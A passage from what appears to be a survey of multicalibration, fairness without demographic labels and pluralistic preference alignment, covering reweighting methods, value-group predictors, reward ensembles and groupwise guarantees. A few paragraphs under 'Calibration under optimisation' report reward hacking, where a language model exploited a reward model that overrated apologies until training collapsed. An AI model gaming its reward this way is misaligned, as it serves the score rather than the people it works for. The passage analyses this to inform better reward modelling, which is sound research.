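This is reasonable for a predictor of whether a chatbot's answer to a factual question is correct, because who asked doesn't affect correctness given the question and the answer.

The assumption fails when communities judge the same reply differently. For the same text, community P (60% of users) preferred the first reply with probability 0.9, and community Q (40%) preferred it with probability 0.2.

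Attributing errors by likelihood then hides the conflict. The text gives no clue to membership, so each judgment has a 60% chance of coming from P and a 40% chance of coming from Q. A score of 0.62 matches the average judgment, so the average error is zero and there is nothing to divide between the communities. The score therefore appears accurate for both, although it is wrong for both.

A person's judgment is evidence of their membership, since someone who chose the first reply has an 87% probability of belonging to P. Weights that took the judgment into account would reveal both errors, but calculating them requires knowing how each community judges. Researchers have tried to learn this from annotators' judgments or stated reasons. Features describing the person could also restore the assumption, if they captured everything about the community that affects its judgments.

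The proxy limit holds even without this assumption, as in the table above, where the two communities disagree about the same pair of replies.

### Protecting the worst-off without naming them

If the data contain neither a proxy nor clusters, a developer can still see which cases the predictor gets badly wrong. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses this information in a training method. The paper addresses services such as speech recognition, where users with a minority accent get worse results and leave, so the next version learns from even fewer of them. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training served both well at first, but one group usually lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds.

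Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Hashimoto and colleagues instead minimise the highest average loss that any moderate reweighting of the data can produce. One such reweighting takes a group that makes up a share α of the data and gives its members a weight of 1/α and everybody else zero. If the permitted reweightings include one for every group of at least that size, the highest average loss is an upper limit on each such group's average loss. In practice, the method gives no weight to cases with losses below a threshold and extra weight to those with the largest losses.

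The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete system for tweets. Crowd workers retyped tweets in African American English or standard English and rated the system. The researchers then used the ratings to simulate how the system's user base would change. For African American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for standard English. The researchers assigned the dialects, so the ratings may differ from those of people who speak them.

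When communities disagree, the method can produce miscalibrated scores. Suppose every pair of replies divides P and Q as above, the loss is squared error, and the smallest protected share is Q's 40%. The method then moves every score from 0.62 to 0.50, which is also the score that minimises the worse-off community's squared error. But it would do the same if there were no communities and each user had a 62% chance of choosing the first reply, and the predictions would then be worse for everyone. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noisy cases can resemble a minority and consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions.

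In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) tried to separate minorities from noise by training a second model, the adversary. It receives each case's features and outcome and gives more weight to regions where the predictor does badly. A simple adversary can find errors that share a pattern but not errors scattered at random, so this method also depends on groups being computationally identifiable.

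They measured AUC, which is how often a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and reported it for the worst-off among groups defined by race and sex.

| Data | Ordinary training | Hashimoto's method, best setting | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school admission | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| Reoffending | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

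The adversary had less information to use in the reoffending data. A linear model could correctly predict race from the features and outcome for 61% of people there, compared with at least 90% in the other two datasets, and the outcomes were noisy. Lahoti and colleagues say that they can guarantee nothing for a group if the features and outcomes contain no information about it. Their method therefore needs much the same information as a proxy does, although nobody has to build a proxy.

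Later methods include Blind Pareto Fairness, from Wang, Yin and colleagues, which protects every sufficiently large group without needlessly harming the others. Sure gives a region more weight only if its error rate is high by a statistically significant margin. This reduces the influence of noise, but Sure still cannot guarantee fairness for any specific demographic group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns its own division into groups, and proves that the algorithm's shortfall depends on how much those groups differ from the true ones.

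Researchers have also used worst-case training for language models, though not always to protect minorities. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a reweighting like Hashimoto's to preference labels, mainly to guard against errors and noise in them. For image generators, *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) proposes reducing the influence of minority judgments because it treats them as less reliable. If those judgments come from a value community, the model then serves that community less well.

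The MaxMin-RLHF method aims to raise the reward of the worst-off group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) explains that the method assumes annotators fall into clusters and fits a separate reward model to each. Its protection therefore depends on how well the clusters match the real communities.

### Missing outcomes instead of missing groups

A developer may know which comments are in a dialect but have few labels showing which of them are toxic. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) addresses this shortage of labels. Its method assumes that the features determine group membership, so it does not help with unrecorded communities.

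A developer can sometimes measure calibration without a label for every case. Suppose a platform wants to check a toxicity filter's scores on comments in one dialect. It has a random sample of toxic comments and a random sample of unlabelled ones, and knows that 10% of all comments are toxic. If 30% of the toxic sample is in the dialect, toxic comments in the dialect make up 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of all comments. If 20% of the unlabelled sample is in the dialect, the dialect's true toxicity rate is 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15. If the filter gives the dialect comments in that sample an average score of 0.25, its scores for the dialect are 0.10 too high on average. Repeating the calculation within each band of scores gives a test of multicalibration.

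Two unlabelled samples can also be enough if their shares of toxic comments are known and different, and they are otherwise alike. Another version uses only positive cases, each paired with the probability that a case like it is positive. Futami and Ishida build a correction algorithm on these estimates. The number of cases it needs grows with log|C| / ε⁴, where |C| is the number of groups and ε is the tolerance.

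On four tabular datasets, estimates from the first two kinds of data were mostly close to those from complete labels. Estimates from positive cases with probabilities were less reliable, probably because the probabilities came from another model. Correction with incomplete labels also improved calibration on face photographs and online comments without a large loss of accuracy. Platt scaling, which adjusts all scores with the same two-parameter curve, often worked about as well.

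The method depends heavily on the overall rate. If the platform in the example wrongly believed that 15% of comments were toxic, it would estimate the dialect's rate at 0.225 and miss most of the error. The toxic sample must also be representative. If moderators found toxic comments through user reports, and users reported comments in the dialect more often than other comments, the sample would overrepresent the dialect and the correction would set its scores too high.

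## Can value communities be found in preference data?

Methods that cluster people by their features miss a community whose members differ from others only in how they judge. Such a community can be found only from the judgments themselves and any reasons people give for them. Some researchers sort the judgments into value groups and train a predictor that takes the group into account. Others fit several reward functions to the overall pattern of disagreement without naming any group. Both approaches can improve predictions. But preference data usually consist of anonymous choices between two replies, and many different sets of communities fit such choices equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that the communities exist.

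### Sorting judgments by the values behind them

Parappan and Henao describe the MultiCalibrated Subjective Task Learner (MC-STL) in *Labels have Human Values*. It predicts how somebody with given values would judge a text. Its groups consist of annotations, meaning single judgments of single texts, and it can form them in three ways:

- From rationales: some datasets attach a short reason to each judgment. An encoder turns each reason into a list of numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm groups the reasons whose numbers are close.
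- From a taxonomy: the psychologist Shalom Schwartz lists ten universal values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Each annotation belongs to one or more of them.
- From sociocultural descriptors: the groups follow the annotator's recorded age group, gender, ethnicity or region.

The first two methods group judgments rather than people, so the clusters of reasons they produce are not yet value communities. An annotator who opposes one action because it is illegal and another because it is unkind could appear in two clusters.

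The predictor turns the text into a list of numbers and adds a learned list (an embedding) for each value group the judgment belongs to. A small neural network then computes the score from the sum. For a judgment based on both universalism and benevolence, the predictor adds both embeddings.

The predictor takes the group as an input, so anyone who uses it has to specify one. In the rationale experiments, Parappan and Henao took the group from the reason given for the same judgment they wanted to predict. A reason about obeying the law is already a clue to the verdict, so some of the improvement probably comes from information that a deployed system would lack. A chatbot, for example, has to choose its reply before the user has judged it or explained the judgment.

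Many of the choices that shaped the groups relied on a psychologist and a language model. Parappan and Henao tried grouping the rationales into two to six clusters. GPT-4o summarised each cluster, and the psychologist picked the largest number of clusters whose summaries were still distinct. For judgments about moral duties, this gave three clusters: care and compassion, protection and obedience to the law, and dignity and autonomy. This procedure can merge two communities that give similar reasons but reach different verdicts.

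GPT-4o also assigned Schwartz's values to the annotations. Ten psychologists each checked 100 of these assignments and accepted 93% overall. Their check could catch a wrong value but not one that GPT-4o had left out.

### Does the training secure multicalibration?

MC-STL's training minimises the ordinary prediction error on each judgment (cross-entropy), a penalty on large embeddings, and a term for each value group. For a group with n judgments, the group term is

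w · n · [ ȳ ln(ȳ/s) + (1 − ȳ) ln((1 − ȳ)/(1 − s)) ],

where ȳ is the share of positive labels in the group, s is the share of the group's scores that lie above ȳ, and w is a weight. The term is zero when s equals ȳ.

This penalty compares only one number per group, so it cannot detect errors at each separate score, as multicalibration requires. It is closer to multiaccuracy but doesn't guarantee that either, because it counts the scores above a threshold instead of averaging them. Suppose a group labels 30% of texts toxic and the threshold is 0.30. A predictor that gives 30% of the texts a score of 0.31 and the rest 0.01 is not penalized, although its average score is only 0.10. A predictor that gives every text 0.30 is perfectly calibrated on the group but is penalized, because a score exactly at the threshold counts as half above it.

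The weight w measures how far the group's overall rate is from the rate in the whole dataset. A community therefore gets a weight of zero if it calls the same share of texts toxic as everyone else, even when it chooses different texts. The men and women in the irony study came close to this.

Most of MC-STL's calibration probably comes from cross-entropy combined with the group embeddings. The version for pairs of replies was well calibrated even though it has no group term, but it does learn a separate scaling factor for each group.

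The evaluation comes closer to multicalibration than the training does. Parappan and Henao sorted each group's scores into ten bands and fitted a straight line to the average score and average outcome in each band. Ideally, the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, although it can hide errors that cancel between bands. The table compares MC-STL with a similar model that receives no group information.

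| Groups | Judgments | Accuracy, without and with groups | Average slope, without and with | Fit to minority answers, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale clusters | Moral duties | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.79, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.58 |
| Schwartz's values | Moral situations | 0.73, 0.80 | 0.53, 0.98 | 0.50, 0.65 |
| Seven value categories | Pairs of chatbot replies | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.94, 1.02 | 0.58, 0.61 |
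| Demographics | Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.68, 0.75 | 0.95, 1.03 | 0.34, 0.44 |
| Demographics | Offensive posts | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.72, 1.00 | 0.31, 0.26 |

Accuracy means AUC, except for pairs of replies, where it is the share of pairs in which the model scored the preferred reply higher. The last column covers only answers that differ from the majority's answer to the same item, and a value of 1 would be a perfect fit. For pairs of replies, it is based on only 74 items with conflicting judgments. The slope for those pairs averaged 0.94 but differed widely between groups. Its standard deviation across groups was 0.55 without group information and 0.05 with it.

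Discarding minority labels before training is common, but it gave the worst calibration in most of these tests. The slope fell to 0.56 on moral duties.

### How well do demographic traits predict judgments?

The last two rows of the table give mixed evidence. In the conversation data, which contain 990 conversations each rated by 60 people, demographic groups raised AUC by 0.07. In the data on offensive posts, which come from 4,309 people in eight world regions, they raised AUC by only 0.02, and the fit to minority answers got worse.

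Parappan and Henao attribute the weaker result to missing information about ethnicity and education. A category such as "Asian" covers contrasting cultures, and calibrating the model to the category averaged out the differences within it. During training, the model's fit to minority answers gradually worsened as its calibration on the recorded groups improved. Better calibration on a broad group can therefore mean worse predictions for dissenters within it.

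An earlier method, which gives the model a written demographic profile of each annotator, did no better than using the text alone. Its AUC was 0.63 on the conversations and 0.60 on the posts, compared with 0.68 and 0.61 for the text-only model. The earlier method used a different text encoder, so the profiles may not explain its lower scores. But Li, Song and colleagues also found that demographic labels made predictions of chatbot-safety ratings slightly worse.

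Demographic traits seem to help predict people's judgments, but how much they help depends on the task and the method. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and audit a population, not to assume that everyone in a group shares one viewpoint. None of these experiments compares demographic groups with rationale clusters on the same judgments, so the larger gains from Schwartz's values don't show that values predict judgments better than demographics do.

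### Reward functions that split as annotators do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses no groups, partly because annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. It replaces the single reward function with an ensemble of reward functions whose weights add up to 1. For each pair of replies, the total weight of the functions that score the first reply higher should equal the share of annotators who prefer it. If 62% of annotators prefer the first reply, functions with 62% of the weight should score it higher.

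Let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first reply and q the total weight of the functions that favour it. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[ (q − p)² ] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of replies from the language model before preference training.

A developer can then train a separate language model on each reward function. The system can show replies from all the models, pick one at random according to the weights, or let users choose. If users choose, somebody again has to match each person with a viewpoint.

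About 1/ε reward functions are enough, however many annotators and prompts there are. Halpern and colleagues prove this by drawing k annotators at random and giving each one's reward function equal weight. For any pair, the expected squared gap between the sample's share and the true share p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the average squared gap is at most 0.01, so a typical gap is at most about 0.1. At least one set of 25 must do as well as this average. The proof doesn't show how to find that set, because nobody has the annotators' reward functions.

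Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with a fixed list of replies and exact preference shares for every pair. This means no fast algorithm can find one in general unless P = NP, although 46 reward functions are always enough for ten replies. The problem is hard because the shares constrain one another. If each person ranks the replies consistently, and 90% prefer reply a to b and 90% prefer b to c, then at least 80% must prefer a to c. With many replies, even deciding whether a set of shares could come from any population of consistent people is NP-hard.

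Halpern and colleagues therefore use a heuristic:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who prefer each reply, using squared error.
2. Subtract the ensemble's current prediction from the observed share for every pair, and train another reward model on what remains.
3. Add the new model to the ensemble and recalculate all the weights to minimise squared error.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until the error on fresh data stops falling.

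Each later model learns to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so it need not correspond to the views of any annotator.

One study built ensembles of eight models on four datasets. People supplied the votes in three of the datasets, averaging 3.5 to 7.6 votes per pair of replies, and ten existing reward models supplied them in the fourth. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models often had a lower squared error than any single reward function that always picks a winner, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

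This is a weak benchmark. When the vote is 62 to 38, a function that always picks the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.38² ≈ 0.144, while a single predictor that outputs 0.62 has none. An ensemble's advantage over such a predictor is that each of its reward functions can train a language model with a definite viewpoint.

The viewpoints were distinct, in that the reward models ranked the same 100 replies differently, but they may not have differed in their values. On a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, the top replies according to five of the models were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in tone, emphasis and length.

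### What can a small community expect?

Pairwise calibration guarantees nothing for any particular community, because it pools everyone's votes and averages the error over pairs. If an ensemble matches 90% of the population perfectly and ignores the other 10%, the share of its weight that favors a reply differs from the share of the population that does by at most 0.1. Its average squared error is then at most 0.01, so it meets the definition for ε = 0.01. If the ensemble consists of the reward functions of 25 randomly chosen annotators, there is a 60% chance that it includes nobody from a community that makes up 2% of the population.

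An ensemble can also be badly wrong about one subject. If its error is 0.5 on the 4% of pairs that concern religious practice and zero elsewhere, its average squared error is 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.01, which is also what the loosest definitions of multicalibration allow. A perfectly calibrated ensemble would be right about every pair, and therefore about every group defined by the text, but it could still misrepresent a group of people.

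Halpern and colleagues also worry about reward functions so extreme that most annotators would reject the behaviour they encourage. They give each function a disagreement score, the probability that it contradicts a random annotator about a random pair. A function is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest achievable score plus a margin that shrinks with ε, where β is at least 2. They prove that a developer can remove all the outliers with a limited loss of calibration. Their procedure ranks the functions by distance from the ensemble's overall shares and removes the most distant ones, up to 1/(β − 1) of the total weight.

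This procedure can remove a minority's views completely. Suppose 80% of people rank all replies one way and 20% rank them in exactly the opposite order. Two reward functions, one for each group, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, are perfectly calibrated. With β = 5, the procedure may remove up to a quarter of the weight, so it deletes the minority's function, and the remaining ensemble represents unanimous agreement. The minority's function doesn't meet the definition of an outlier, because its score of 0.8 is below the threshold of 5 × 0.2 = 1.

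The disagreement score measures how unusual a view is, so it cannot separate harmful views from unpopular ones. Halpern and colleagues' training procedure doesn't include this pruning step, and a developer who adds it should check whose views it removes.

### Why anonymous choices hide communities

Even perfect pairwise calibration doesn't reveal which communities exist. The table shows three populations that make the same pairwise choices. In it, "abc" stands for a person who ranks reply a first, b second and c third.

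| Population | Prefer a to b | Prefer b to c | Prefer a to c | First choice among all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half abc, half cba | 50% | 50% | 50% | a 50%, c 50% |
| Half bac, half cab | 50% | 50% | 50% | b 50%, c 50% |
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | one third each |

If the first population is the true one, an ensemble with one reward function for bac and one for cab is perfectly pairwise calibrated, but neither function represents anybody. A chatbot trained on the bac function would favour reply b, which is nobody's first choice. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous pairwise data can't identify the true mixture, and aim only for some ensemble that matches the shares.

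*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a standard statistical model in which people's utilities for the replies follow a joint normal distribution. The correlations describe whether people who like one reply also tend to like another. If all replies have the same average utility, every pair splits 50/50 whatever the correlations are. With three or more replies, infinitely many versions of the model produce the same pairwise shares.

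Asking people to choose the best of three replies fixes this in their model. For any three replies,

share who rank them abc = share who prefer b to c − share who choose b as the best of three.

This gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in the first population and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the second, so the extra question separates the two populations.

Two pairwise judgments per person are also enough to distinguish the two populations, provided the dataset records that the same person made both. Everybody who prefers a to b also prefers b to c in the first population, but prefers c to b in the second.

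### Stable disagreement or noise?

A 50/50 split can also arise when everybody is undecided. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that asking people the same question twice can distinguish indecision from stable disagreement.

In a population where 60% of users belong to community P and 40% to community Q, each person in P chooses the first of two replies 90% of the time, and each person in Q chooses the second 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen people then disagree 47% of the time, but one randomly chosen person who answers twice gives different answers only 24% of the time. If every user instead had the same 62% chance of choosing the first reply, both figures would be 47%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two figures is half the variance between people's average answers, with answers coded as +1 and −1. The calculation assumes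 that people don't remember and repeat their first answer.

Some annotators may have no preference and choose only because the form requires an answer. Letting them abstain reveals this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues for collecting richer feedback, such as answers with three options.

When the variance between people is only 0.1 from the chosen threshold, Saravanan and colleagues' worst-case bound requires about 15,000 people to answer the same question twice to classify a single pair of replies with 95% confidence. In simulations with larger differences, at most 64 repeated answers and 64 answers with an option to abstain were enough, alongside 512 ordinary ones. Even a precise estimate of stable disagreement about one pair doesn't show which people share values, because two opposed communities and a population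 of unrelated individuals can produce the same variance.

Anonymous choices also don't show how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. On average, users value long and short summaries more than medium ones, but a standard training method favours the medium length. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. Pairing each judgment with another by the same user allows an approximate correction.

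### Finding communities from many judgments per person

Some datasets contain enough judgments from each person to look for communities across many questions. For the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators were asked to rank replies by their own preferences and values, and one annotator completed 249 conversations.

Recovering groups from such records can still be difficult. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups that favoured concise, detailed or technical replies. Each rater judged 15 to 18 prompts. Clustering the raters by the content and length of the replies they chose only partly recovered the groups, with an agreement of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Training a separate reward model for each cluster still raised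 accuracy from 47% to 68%, so imperfect clusters can be useful. Differences in values would probably be harder to detect than differences in length.

A cluster that improves predictions may not be a community. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether the group reappears when the data are resampled, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether it adds information beyond simple descriptors or a few earlier answers. If a developer gives the group a name such as "traditionalists", people should confirm that interpretation.

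A real community can also be too small to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* tested the separate reward models of MaxMin-RLHF in a setting where a majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The minority's results approached the majority's only once the minority made up about 20% of the population. *SharedRep-RLHF* reduces this problem by using everyone's data to learn the traits that groups share and each group's own data to learn only the differences. Its analysis assumes that the developer already knows which group each annotator belongs to.

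## What does a protected group gain?

A more accurate score helps a group only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a platform's loss is c₁ when it shows a toxic comment and c₀ when it hides a harmless one. If a comment has probability v of being toxic, hiding it has the lower expected loss when v·c₁ > (1 − v)·c₀, that is, when v is above c₀/(c₀ + c₁).

Correcting the invented filter lowered the score of the 200 dialect comments from 0.6 to their true rate of toxicity, 0.3. If showing a toxic comment is as bad as hiding a harmless one, the platform hides comments that score above 0.5. It therefore stops hiding these 200, which restores 140 harmless comments and reduces its mistakes from 140 to 60. If showing a toxic comment is three times as bad as hiding a harmless one, the threshold is 0.25 and the platform still hides all 200, so the speakers gain nothing from the correction.

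More accurate scores can even make a group worse off. If the filter had scored comments in the dialect 0.3 when the true rate was 0.6, correcting the scores would lead a platform with a threshold of 0.5 to hide all 200 comments, 80 of them harmless. The threshold reflects how the platform weighs hiding a harmless comment against leaving up a harmful one, and the people who write the comments may weigh these mistakes differently.

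### One predictor for many users

Different users of the same score can have different costs. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, give the example of a predictor of infection, which could inform whether a person may go for a walk or work in a nursing home. They call a predictor an omnipredictor if it serves every such user about as well as a rule built for that user alone. A loss function ℓ gives the cost of an action for each outcome. The predictor f is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a class C of comparison rules if, for every loss in the family, there is a function k that turns scores into actions such that

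E[ ℓ(y, k(f(x))) ] ≤ min over c in C of E[ ℓ(y, c(x)) ] + δ.

The function k depends on the loss but needs no further data. It picks the action that would be best if the score were the true probability, as the platform did with its threshold.

Gopalan and colleagues proved that a predictor multicalibrated on C is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that change by at most B per unit of action, with δ = 2αB. A loss is convex if each further step away from the best action adds at least as much loss as the step before. Here C contains both yes/no groups and rules that recommend actions, and α limits the correlation between a rule's actions and the outcome among cases with the same score.

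This works because, among cases with the same score v, no rule in C is noticeably correlated with the outcome, so a rule gains almost nothing by varying its action across them. With a convex loss, it would do about as well or better by always taking its average action. The best single action depends only on the share of these cases in which the outcome holds, and calibration makes that share v. A user who treats v as the true probability therefore does about as well as any rule in C. Gopalan and colleagues show that this result can fail if the loss isn't convex.

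A predictor can have a low average loss and still have a high loss in one group. To match the best rule within each group, it must be multicalibrated on every combination of a group and a rule. If decision trees of depth 3 define the groups and trees of depth 2 define the rules, the predictor must be multicalibrated on trees of depth 5. If it is multicalibrated only on the group itself, the group's members are guaranteed only that no other rule based on the score alone would do much better for them.

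The guarantee also weakens as groups shrink. With α = 0.01, B = 1 and rules whose actions lie between 0 and 1, the permitted excess loss is 0.08 for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, it is 2, which is more than the range of most losses on that scale.

Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, prove a better bound: excess loss is at most proportional to ε/√mass. At ε = 0.01 and a mass of 0.02, that is about 0.07, ignoring constants. Their predictor also handles non-convex losses and needs a weaker form of calibration, which groups together all cases with scores up to some threshold and tests them as one set. An intensive-care doctor who cares about yes/no errors and an actuary who needs exact probabilities could use the same predictor, each for their own patients. But the developer must fix the groups, the losses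 and the comparison rules before training.

### Good decisions without accurate groups

An omnipredictor need not be accurate for any group, or even on average. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, proved this by showing that an omnipredictor remains one when any of its scores are moved closer to the truth. Suppose the outcome is certain for half of all cases and impossible for the rest, but no rule in C can tell them apart. A score of 0.5 for everybody is about as useful as the best rule. Raising the score to 1 for the cases that have the outcome, and leaving the others at 0.5, gives a predictor that works at least as well for every user, but its average score is 0.75 while the true rate is 0.5.

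This matters because omniprediction can be easier to achieve than multicalibration. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, proved that learning a multicalibrated predictor is strictly harder, although Casacuberta and colleagues point out that this depends on how one measures calibration error. A developer who cares only about decision quality may therefore choose a method that gives no group an accurate score.

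### When users want different things

Omniprediction suits people who agree on the outcomes but disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. Two readers who filter their own feeds can each get a good rule from the same toxicity scores, with one hiding comments above 0.25 and the other hiding those above 0.75. If the platform has to set one threshold for both, a comment scored 0.5 will displease one of them, and omniprediction provides no way to choose between their rules.

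Value communities often disagree about the outcome itself. When communities P and Q disagree about a pair of replies, anyone who acts on the pooled score of 0.62 picks the reply that only 20% of Q prefer. The theorem still holds because its losses depend on a random user's preference, not on Q's.

### Labels from outsiders

A score can be calibrated on a group and still reflect only what outsiders think of the group. Suppose outsiders mark 30% of the comments in a dialect as toxic, but speakers of the dialect would mark only 10%. Giving every comment a score of 0.3 is calibrated to the outsiders' labels, and a platform that hides comments scoring above 0.25 would hide them all. If the speakers' labels were used instead, the score would be 0.1 and the platform would show the comments.

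An audit can't find this error if it uses labels from the same annotators. Finer groups and more labels only make the score follow the outsiders' judgments more closely. Recruiting a few annotators who speak the dialect doesn't help much either. If one annotator in ten speaks it, the pooled rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28, which is still above the threshold. The developer has to decide that the speakers' judgments are the right outcome for these comments, because the definition of multicalibration doesn't specify whose judgments to use.

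### Calibration under optimisation

A reward model faces another problem, because developers use it to change the replies it scores. They fit it to pairs of replies from a starting model and then train the language model to get higher scores. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show that the reward model becomes less accurate as the language model's replies move away from the original ones. Even unlimited data on the original replies would not fix this, because when a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, its best fit for those replies generally differs from its best fit for the new ones. Liu and colleagues likewise note that good predictions on the original replies do not guarantee good behaviour on the replies of the optimised model.

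Training tends to push a language model toward replies that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The language model persistently exploited this error, and training collapsed.

These papers are about accuracy in general, but the same mechanism can break calibration within a group. Suppose a predictor estimates how likely members of a community are to prefer a reply over a standard alternative. Of the replies it scores 0.8, 90% contain no apology and are preferred 85% of the time. The other 10% contain an apology and are preferred 35% of the time. The average is 80%, so the predictor is calibrated at that score. But if every reply with an apology gets 0.8, a language model can get that score by apologising. If it always apologises, its replies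 still score 0.8, but members prefer them only 35% of the time.

Adding "replies with an apology, judged by this community" to the collection would have corrected the score beforehand. The score stays calibrated on that group when apologies become more common, provided the apologetic replies stay similar. But the developer would have to anticipate every feature that training might exploit. Small communities are probably at greater risk because they supply fewer labels for learning the correction.

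Ackermann and colleagues avoid collecting new labels by reweighting the old ones. They weight each labelled pair by how likely the current model is to produce its two replies, relative to the starting model, so a pair that has become five times as likely counts five times as much. They then refit the reward model and continue training, and they report better results than standard methods on summaries and chatbot replies. Their error bound grows with the largest weight, so the method works less well the further the model has moved from its starting point. A common alternative is to penalise the language model for moving far, which slows the loss of accuracy but also limits what training can achieve.

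### Accuracy and past injustice

Even a perfect predictor may be the wrong basis for a decision. In the mortgage example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a bank with unlimited, detailed data might correctly predict that fewer members of the disadvantaged community will repay, because past discrimination has left them with lower salaries. The researchers accept that preferential treatment may be appropriate in such cases. One form, which they call "corrective discrimination", deliberately balances error rates across groups, which makes predictions somewhat less accurate.

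Balancing error rates across groups can do harm. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genomics company that lowered the predicted risk for Ashkenazi Jews to balance its error rates would mislead the people who most need the warning. Multicalibration instead requires the company to predict accurately within the Ashkenazi population and outside it, and not to rely on ancestry alone.

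Accurate scores can be combined with corrective decisions, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest studying how. If a bank normally lends to applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 0.7, it could lower the threshold to 0.6 for a community with a claim to redress. Calibrated scores would let the bank estimate the cost, since about 40% of the borrowers scored 0.6 will default. Inflating the scores would hide that cost. But multicalibration doesn't require the bank to lower the threshold, so the community needs a separate commitment about decisions.

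### Comparing each group with its own best

A developer can also skip the scores and make a guarantee about the replies people receive. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) does this, and its result is probably the closest to a multicalibration guarantee for alignment itself.

They consider one prompt with a fixed list of m candidate replies. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each reply, which the developer never sees. A lottery is a set of probabilities for giving out the replies, and a policy may use different lotteries for users in different groups. The groups may overlap, and the developer must name them before training. A group's welfare is the average utility its members receive. The benchmark is the highest welfare the group could get from any single lottery, and

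distortion = benchmark welfare / welfare under the policy.

A distortion of 1.25 means that the group gets 80% of its benchmark. Distortion can fall below 1 because a policy can give different members of a group different lotteries, while the benchmark uses one lottery for the whole group. Every lottery must stay within a set distance of a reference lottery, for the same reason that developers keep a language model close to its starting point.

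If groups don't overlap, the developer can solve a separate problem for each. But if the groups include women and people over 45, a woman over 45 belongs to both and gets only one lottery. Learning a lottery for every combination of memberships would meet all the benchmarks, but K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, and most would have little data.

Brodkey and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF):

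1. Give every group its own lottery, initially the reference lottery, and an equal weight.
2. When a user arrives, mix the lotteries of all the groups the user belongs to, mainly according to their weights.
3. Draw one reply from the mix and another at random from the remaining replies, and ask the user which is better.
4. Give the winner a positive score and the loser a negative one, with larger scores for surprising results.
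5. For each of the user's groups, raise the weight if the group's lottery would have scored better than the mix and lower it if worse. Shift the lottery towards the winner, and pull it back if it strays too far from the reference.
6. Repeat for all users. The final policy averages the mixes from every round.

If the mix gives reply A a probability of 0.1 and reply B a probability of 0.3, and A wins, A scores +0.75 and B scores −0.25. The mix scores 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0, so a group's lottery that scores above 0 would have served this user better than the mix.

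This design avoids two of the earlier problems because the group's own members make the judgments and the algorithm keeps collecting judgments on replies that the current policy is likely to give. The second advantage depends partly on the fixed list of replies, since a real language model can produce replies that nobody has judged.

### What the bound promises

After T users, with probability at least 1 − δ, no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than ε on average within a group, where ε is the chance of winning a comparison minus the chance of losing it. For a group with mass p,

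ε = 8·√( (m − 1)·H / (T·p) ) + 8·(m − 1)·H / (T·p).

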